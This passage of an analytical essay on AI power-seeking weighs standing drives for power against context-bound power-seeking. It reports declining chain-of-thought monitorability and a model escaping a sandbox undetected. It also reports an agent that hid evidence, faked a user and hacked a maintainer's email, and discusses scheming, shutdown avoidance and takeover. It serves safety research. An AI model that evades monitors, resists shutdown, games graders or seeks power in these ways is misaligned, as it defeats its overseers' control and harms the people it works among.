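Such indirect tests would matter less if developers could read an agent's motives directly. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute [AISI], 2026) explains that developers currently rely mostly on a second AI model to review the agent's actions and written reasoning. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Mikulik, 2025) recommended reading this reasoning for signs of intent to misbehave, but warned that the opportunity to do so might be fragile.

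*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that AISI tested new models before release and found that, by December 2026, many of the properties that make monitoring possible were declining, some faster than the institute had expected.

One of these is the need to write reasoning down at all. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing down any working. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.

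This matters most when an agent reasons its way to seeking power, because an agent that has to work out why a password would help is more likely to write the reason down than one acting from habit. But a person needs far less than 40 minutes to notice that a password would help, so a model that can silently do maths that takes a person 40 minutes could probably notice this silently too. Monitors may therefore lose their best evidence of the kind of power-seeking that was easiest to detect from written reasoning.

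Monitoring actions alone also has limits. 凤凰网 reports that in AISI's weakest simulated sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with under 15% for earlier models. AISI had asked the model to try to escape and tested a version with its safeguards switched off. The model still refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex steps. These figures measure the model's ability to escape when asked, not whether it would try without being asked.

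The remaining option is to read the activations. In December 2026, Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, had turned towards work that could help safety within about 18 months. One reason was concern that more of a model's thinking happens outside its written reasoning. A year earlier, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* had described a similar move at Google DeepMind, away from attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks.

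*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an Anthropic tool that translates activations into text. Two copies of a model are trained together. The first turns a set of activations into a written description, and the second tries to rebuild the activations from that description alone. Both get a higher reward the closer the reconstruction is, so training tends to favor descriptions that carry more information about the activations.

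Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, this tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers confirmed their main examples by other methods. They needed to because the training rewards a description only for helping the second copy, not directly for being true or easy to understand. Lindsey likewise considers such tools useful enough to support monitors that Anthropic already runs, but not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

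Other internal signals support the same conclusion. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that an activation monitor detected signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward in training. The suppression result is better evidence of a motive than a description is, because it shows the representation affected what the model did.

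Nobody has yet done this for a standing drive for power. An accurate description, such as "wants more machine hours in reserve", might fit both a prudent agent and one with a drive for power. To tell them apart, researchers would have to take the reading in a situation where power is useless, or suppress the agent's estimate of how useful the hours are and check whether it still wants them.

### Removing the benefit, and its return

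There is a strong case that context-bound power-seeking is easier to fix. Once the cluster's operators lift the time limits, the agent that reasons afresh stops reserving extra hours at the next job, without retraining. The clearer shutdown instructions worked about as quickly on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers can also retrain a triggered habit on familiar jobs by penalising reservations that don't help.

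A standing drive is harder to detect and remove because developers need distinguishing situations for every kind of power the agent values, though regret-based training might find some of them. Reward-seeking is worse in one respect. Training can penalise an agent that hoards useless hours, but not a model that gets full reward everywhere by correctly predicting its grader.

An agent that understood its grader could learn where hoarding loses points and hoard elsewhere. Højmark and colleagues raise this problem for reward-seeking, where training may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward in particular settings without changing its preferences. If the same happened with power-seeking, the agent would look context-bound because it knew when to hold back, and developers could mistake this for a successful repair.

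Removing the time limits stops context-bound power-seeking only while the limits are gone. If the operators bring them back, the agent starts reserving extra hours again, which is what the operators want on the cluster. In another job, the same reasoning might lead the agent to take a password it should not have. Developers cannot train that reasoning away as an error, because the password would help the agent do the job.

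Developers can make the agent care more about staying within its permissions, but this may not be enough when a job is very valuable. Suppose obedience is worth 0.25 to the agent that reasons afresh, which was enough to stop it from taking extra hours worth 0.20. If the job is twice as valuable, the extra hours are worth 2 × 0.25 − 0.05 = 0.45, more than obedience is worth, so the agent disobeys. A standing drive of 0.10 would raise this to 0.55. The drive adds the same amount whatever the job is worth, so it makes less difference to the agent's choice as the stakes rise. An agent that treated some permissions as absolute would not weigh them against the value of the job.

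Context-bound power-seeking can also be easier to miss in testing. Suppose it appears in one situation in 1,000. A set of 500 randomly chosen tests would have only about a 39% chance of including such a situation, while a million uses after release would include about 1,000. An intrinsic drive that affected 5% of ordinary choices would appear about 25 times in the same 500 tests, although testers might mistake each case for caution. The right prompt can bring a behaviour back after retraining or inoculation prompting, so neither removes the difficulty.

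If developers completely removed a standing drive, they would not have to remove it again unless later training rebuilt it. But developers who rely on removing the benefit of power have to remove that benefit everywhere the agent works, including in settings that no test covered.

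## What does each possibility mean for the risk of catastrophe?

If developers overlook one setting where power still helps an agent, they may lose only a few machine hours. A catastrophe would require the agent to seek and gain power over people on a very large scale.

### The standard argument and its conditions

The usual case for expecting this treats power as a means. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, gave a leading version, which Thorstad summarises as six claims about the period up to 2070:

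1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents, and to afford them.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Aligned agents, whose goals are the ones people intended, will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some misaligned agents will seek power over humans in high-impact ways.
5. This will grow until humanity as a whole has lost its power.
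6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Instrumental convergence supports the claims about alignment and power-seeking. If power helps with nearly every goal, it is hard to find a useful goal that would not lead an agent to seek it.

In another essay, Carlsmith admits he left this idea too vague in earlier work, and sets out the conditions an agent must meet before it would "go rogue", meaning gain or keep power in ways people did not intend. One set concerns agency. The agent must be able to make plans, its plans must drive what it does, and it must be coherent enough to carry them out. It must also consider rogue plans.

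Another set of conditions concerns motivation. The agent must care at least a little about outcomes in the world, over a period long enough to gain power and then use it. An agent with ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from extra computers, but it would not have time to hack into them.

Finally, going rogue must look better to the agent than its best alternative. Carlsmith's example is an employee who could hack her company's payment system and escape with $10 million. Her choice depends on how content she is with her job, how much she wants the money, how much she dislikes lying and stealing, and how much she fears getting caught. A simple formula combines these. She steals if

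p · (A − I) − (1 − p) · F > S

- p is the chance of success.
- A is her ambition, the value she places on what she would gain.
- I is her inhibition, how much she dislikes what she would have to do.
- F is her failure aversion, how bad a failed attempt would be.
- S is her satisfaction with the honest alternative.

If p = 0.5, A = 30, I = 5, F = 8 and S = 10, the left side is 12.5 − 4 = 8.5, and she stays honest.

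Carlsmith expects AI agents to meet the agency and motivation conditions, or something close to them, by default, because companies want agents that can run a business or complete a week-long project. He is less sure about the incentives. The classic argument simplifies them by assuming a superintelligent agent that can take over the world easily and by many routes. Then p is close to 1, so F hardly matters, and I shrinks because the agent can choose a route it doesn't mind. The incentive then depends only on whether A is greater than S, so even a slight benefit from power would be enough.

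### What a standing drive removes and adds

A standing drive adds a term w to A, the value of having the power for its own sake. If the employee also valued money for its own sake, with w = 4, the left side would rise to 14.5 − 4 = 10.5 and she would steal.

| Condition | Power as a means, by fresh reasoning | Standing drive |
|---|---|---|
| A further goal that power would serve | Needed | Not needed |
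| Working out that power would help | Needed | Not needed |
| Time to gain the power | Needed | Needed |
| Time to use it afterwards | Needed | Not needed |
| Ability to plan and carry out a takeover | Needed | Needed |
| Going rogue looks better than the alternative | Needed | Needed, but w counts towards it |
| Training that creates a broad drive and leaves it in place | Not needed | Needed |

Ngo similarly argues that an agent with power as a final goal might seek influence while lacking many of the traits of a goal-directed agent. He lists six such traits: the agent is aware of itself as part of the world, makes plans, judges them by their outcomes, cares about large-scale effects, works as a unified whole and adapts its plans.

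But lacking them would also make the agent worse at getting power. An agent that grabs whatever machine hours it sees, without a plan, is unlikely to overthrow anyone, and neither is an agent acting from habit. Still, Ngo argues that a large population of agents with short-sighted drives might gain power the way humans came to dominate the Earth, with many individuals each expanding their own influence a little and no one planning over centuries. People would be watching the agents, though, and could intervene.

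The drive makes the most difference to an agent whose other goals are already satisfied. Suppose the cluster agent has finished all its work and could take control of the data centre with no risk and no moral qualms. Power would not help with any of its other goals, so without a drive A equals S and it has no reason to act. Even a drive with w = 0.001 would make it prefer to take control. By contrast, an agent that wants to compute ever more digits of pi already has a reason to take control, and the drive only strengthens that reason.

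### Would a trained agent resist shutdown somewhere new?

The standard argument considers what most possible goals would favour, but developers do not choose an agent's goals at random. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) asked whether the argument's conclusion still holds when training has narrowed the set of possible goals.

Krakovna and Kramar define a training-compatible goal set, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are the best available in all the states it visited during training. In the original CoinRun, for example, the set includes both reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. They assume that the agent learns one goal from this set, with each equally likely.

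The agent then enters a new situation where it can shut down or carry on. From there it can reach only states it never visited in training. The training rewards don't constrain how much it values these states, so swapping the values of two of them gives another goal that fits training equally well.

Suppose shutdown is worth 6, which the agent receives once. It could instead move to any of nine other states, each worth 1 per step, and stay there. With a discount rate of 0.8, staying is worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, so the agent shuts down. If we swap the value of shutdown with that of one of the nine states, shutdown is worth 1 and staying in that state is worth 6 × 5 = 30, so the agent carries on. Each of the nine possible swaps gives a different goal. For every goal that leads the agent to shut down, at least nine lead it to carry on.

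In general, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals lead the agent to avoid shutdown, where n is the number of new states it could revisit often enough for the visits, with later ones discounted, to add up to more than one. A more patient agent gives more weight to later visits, so more states qualify.

Krakovna and Kramar list their assumptions and ask other researchers to test them. Several look doubtful for a language-model agent.

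- They assume that no state has a negative value. Suppose instead that shutting down costs 1 and each of the other states costs 2 per step. After an exchange, shutdown costs 2 and the cheapest way of staying costs 1 × 5 = 5, so the agent still shuts down. An agent trained to finish quickly might value its time in this way.
- They assume that the agent can't get back to any familiar state. A cluster agent moved to another data centre will probably still find jobs like the ones it knows.
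- They assume that every compatible goal is equally likely. Inductive biases make some goals much more likely than others, and an agent that has learned to do what its operators want can apply that goal to states it has never seen.
- They assume that the agent learns a goal at all, which an agent acting from habit does not.

The theorem therefore gives a reason to worry about agents in very unfamiliar situations, but its n/(n + 1) figure is not a forecast. Gemini 2.5 Pro's perfect compliance with clear shutdown instructions does not refute the theorem, because models get a lot of training in following instructions.

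The theorem also gives little evidence about whether the resulting power-seeking is intrinsic. In the example, the agent stays on as a means of reaching a state it values. The set also includes goals of having power for its own sake, if no training situation penalised them, but the proof doesn't show that such goals are especially likely.

### When more power is hard to define

Tarsney uses a choice like this one to prove that no general measure of power ranks every pair of options. A budget meeting has four possible outcomes. The agent can have a veto, which rules out one outcome of its choice and leaves the others with a probability of 1/3 each. Or it can have influence, which raises the probability of one outcome of its choice to 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each.

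| Agent | Expected value of the veto | Expected value of influence |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1, one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1, three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An observer who knows nothing about the agent's goals can't tell which position it will choose. Instrumental convergence therefore doesn't predict what an agent will do in cases like this, which may be common in practice.

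Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. Whatever an agent wants, if it maximises expected utility, no position is better for it than absolute power, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Such an agent would be tempted to seek this power unless it already had very good prospects or stood to lose a lot by trying. If future agents instead have many rivals and none of them can hope to dominate, we may learn relatively little about their behaviour from instrumental convergence.

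A standing drive doesn't depend on a general ranking of power. An agent that values machine hours for themselves will choose them over a veto, even if the veto would serve its other goals better. Someone could predict this choice, but only by knowing exactly what the agent valued. Instrumental convergence was appealing because it seemed to allow predictions without any information about an agent's final goals.

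Tarsney also considers agents with an intrinsic attraction or aversion to power, and suggests that if we know nothing about an agent, neither is more likely. If Turner's argument is right, attraction is more likely, since training often rewards gaining power. Safety training might instead favour aversion by penalising unauthorised access.

One agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all go along with any suggestion, so each has complete power over the toppings. Agents compete for power when they want different things and won't defer to one another. An agent that hoards computing time on a half-empty cluster therefore deprives nobody, but one that valued control over people's decisions would be in conflict with them from the start.

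### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad grants that many agents may seek some power, as most people seek a salary. But the argument for catastrophe requires that a wide range of agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Such an agent would have to care far too little about what happens to people, or value its own goals so much that they outweighed its concern for people.

Thorstad (2024) argues in the working paper *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that the mathematical results do not establish that agents would take control of humanity. Krakovna and Kramar's theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, which an agent could do without taking such control. Turner and colleagues conjecture that their agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but do not argue for this in detail. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow has argued that disempowering people might reduce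 an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with.

The working paper also objects that such theorems assume almost nothing about the people who design the agents, and that they treat the agents as clever enough to defeat humanity but too simple to respond to moral reasons not to. Thorstad notes that existing models already reproduce many human moral judgements.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) adds an objection to predicting behavior by counting goals. In its example, Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100, and so would help her. Swapping the values describes someone who would rob her, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of bad value functions without making a crime more likely. This weakens the inference that an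 agent will probably avoid shutdown because most ways of rearranging its values would lead it to do so.

Objections to counting goals don't affect the case for a standing drive, because Turner argues that repeated rewards build the drive, however many other goals would favour power. The objection about designers still applies, since developers can choose training tasks that penalise hoarding. The objection about degree applies too. Someone who argues that an agent will love power must also argue that it will love power more than everything it would have to sacrifice, including any concern for people. If that concern is about people losing control, the agent can't avoid it by choosing a different route, because every route ends with people losing control.

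Thorstad also discusses the agents that collected useless keys. He accepts that a simple agent might come to want keys for their own sake, but he thinks this is much less likely for a language model, because any current model can explain why it is a mistake to collect keys and ignore chests. When he asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

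Being able to explain a mistake does little to prevent it. The misers Mill described presumably knew what money was for, but hoarded it anyway. GPT-OSS-20B sometimes picked up a key when there was no door to open, and the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face could probably have explained why breaking into a company is wrong. Thorstad makes a stronger point when he says that no known case of goal misgeneralization comes close to the degree needed for catastrophe, and picking up a useless key certainly doesn't.

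### How large a drive, and how large a task

How far an agent will go to gain power depends on how its desire for power grows as more becomes available. The table compares four simple agents, with power measured in machine hours on the cluster.

| Agent | Value of 10 extra hours | Value of 1,000 | Value of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing drive with a limit: 0.05 an hour for the first ten | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
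| Standing drive without a limit: 0.001 an hour | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 |
| One ordinary job worth 1 | At most 0.3 | At most 0.3 | At most 0.3 |
| Open-ended task that gains 0.001 from each hour | 0.01 | 1 | 1,000 |

(The ordinary job already has a 70% chance of finishing, so extra hours can add at most 0.3.)

Suppose that breaking into another company's computers is worth −5 to each agent, counting its scruples and the risk of failure. The agent with the limited drive and the one with the ordinary job would never do it, but the other two would if more than 5,000 hours were at stake.

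A small test could mislead testers about which drive is dangerous. If they offer ten useless hours for a penalty of 0.05, the agent with the limited drive accepts and the agent with the unlimited drive refuses. The testers would flag the wasteful but fairly harmless agent and pass the more dangerous one. An operator could also satisfy the limited drive just by letting the agent keep ten hours.

Impatience also makes a drive easier to notice. Suppose an agent can seize ten hours now, which its operators will notice, or behave well for a year and then take 1,000. If it halves the value of hours for each month of delay, the 1,000 hours are worth only 1,000 × 0.5¹² ≈ 0.24 hours now, so it takes the ten. If it discounts by only 5% a month, they are worth about 540, so it waits.

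We don't know which kind of drive training would produce. If training rewarded the agent for reserving a few hours but never for reserving many, the agent might learn to value only a modest reserve. But an agent trained on small jobs may have had no opportunity to want more. Ngo expects goals learned in small settings to extend to larger ones, because agents apply the concepts they already have to new situations. He points out that some people try to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never selected for that.

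A standing drive for power remains even after an agent's other goals are corrected, so good intentions would restrain the agent only if they outweighed the drive. If the drive has no limit, good intentions might outweigh it in every case where little power is at stake, but not in one where a very large amount is.

Context-bound power-seeking can also become large-scale. The agent with the open-ended task behaves exactly like the one with the unlimited drive until the task ends, and a task like "calculate as many digits as possible" never ends. Carlsmith thinks that many useful tasks are too short to encourage large-scale power-seeking, and sees no strong commercial case for agents that plan over unlimited periods. But some jobs take years, such as helping a company grow or managing a pension. If developers gave most agents short tasks with clear endings, they would remove much of the danger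 from context-bound power-seeking but less of the danger from a standing drive.

They can also limit what an agent could gain. Carlsmith distinguishes motivation control, which shapes what an agent wants, from option control, which shapes what it can do. Societies use both against theft, by teaching children that stealing is wrong and by making it hard to get away with. Option control would restrain both dangerous agents in the table as long as they could get no more than 5,000 hours. Carlsmith doubts that this can last. He thinks that if AI development continues unabated, it will be hard to avoid a situation in which humanity keeps its power only because AI systems don't choose to take it, or because active efforts to restrain them succeed.

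### Behaving well until training is over

The patient agent that waits a year is close to what Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, calls a schemer, an AI that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. A schemer must understand that it is in training and what training rewards, care about what happens after the episode, and believe that scoring well now will bring more power later.

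An episode here is the period over which training pushes the model to do well, which may differ from what developers call an episode. If the cluster agent's reward depends only on the present job, the episode ends with that job. Wanting to finish the job is then a within-episode goal, while wanting to still have spare hours next month extends beyond the episode.

Before the agent understands its situation, training works against beyond-episode goals whenever they lead it to sacrifice reward. Once it does, it can deliberately give up spare hours and keep the goal, like the influence-seeking essay marker in Christiano's 2019 argument.

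A standing drive could easily extend beyond the episode. Carlsmith notes that goals may not come with time limits by default, and an agent that values having power has no obvious reason to stop valuing it when a job ends. The usual schemer faces the risk that further training will change its goals before it can act on them. An agent that valued its own survival, or the empowerment of AI systems in general, could accept such changes and still expect to get what it wanted.

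Carlsmith considers these possibilities but finds several of them speculative or dependent on much more specific goals. A wide variety of goals would motivate scheming, but, as with Christiano's influence-seekers, that variety is no reason to expect a drive for survival or power in particular.

Context-bound power-seeking leads to scheming only if the agent's goals last long enough. The agent calculating pi has something to gain from a later opportunity, unlike the agent with one ordinary job. An agent that wants only a high score on the present episode isn't a schemer, though Carlsmith warns that it might still fake good behaviour, or even try to escape or take over, if that would raise its score. It would be easier to expose than a schemer, because it should reveal its misbehaviour if developers truthfully offered to reward it for doing so.

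Carlsmith's gut estimate was about a 25% chance of scheming for a model that pursues goals coherently, understands its situation, is somewhat better than humans and has had ordinary training on varied, long, real-world tasks. The estimate covers schemers with any final goal, so the chance of a schemer with a standing drive for power should be lower. He also thinks fairly simple measures might reduce the risk, such as training on shorter tasks, or searching for goals that extend beyond the training episode and penalising them before the model understands its situation.

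### Christiano's 2026 warning

In November 2026, Paul Christiano opened a series of lectures in Toronto by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) quotes his explanation that AI systems would be pursuing goals and in control, and that people would be as unable to stop them as a private citizen is to stop the US military. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the risk over the next year was closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers didn't take precautions that slowed them down. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three on the current course.

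*'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports reasoning that does not require a standing drive for power. The reasoning is that training gives models an incentive to get high scores, which is different from teaching them to help people, and as they become more capable they learn to game the grading. Christiano's example came from a UK AI Security Institute evaluation earlier in the year. A Claude agent posted malicious code on the software-sharing site GitHub to complete a challenge. When a human maintainer stood in its way, it hid evidence of what it had done, invented a second user to vouch for the code and hacked the maintainer's email.

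In Carlsmith's terms, the agent could plan, considered rogue options and showed little inhibition. The incident does not show much ambition, because the agent only wanted to complete one challenge. It therefore fits context-bound power-seeking, as does the Hugging Face break-in. For such behaviour to become a takeover, an agent would need a much larger goal, or would have to conclude that controlling its graders was the safest way to keep its score high. A superintelligent agent might find it easy to take control, but one that values a high score only until the episode ends would have to do so within that time.

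The lectures also covered why people might struggle to stop such a system. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano as saying that AI systems already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants. A system resisting control could also recruit human allies, set people with conflicting aims against one another, and leave the public unsure whether to blame the AI, a government or a technology company. These tactics would work equally well for intrinsic and context-bound power-seeking.

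The two kinds of power-seeking might respond differently to the remedies Christiano discussed. According to Patel's summary, fixing reward hacks and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but Christiano thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of keeping superintelligence under control. Better graders directly reduce the reward for gaming, but they would do less to weaken a drive that formed while the grading was correct, because that also requires situations where a model with the drive acts differently from one without it.
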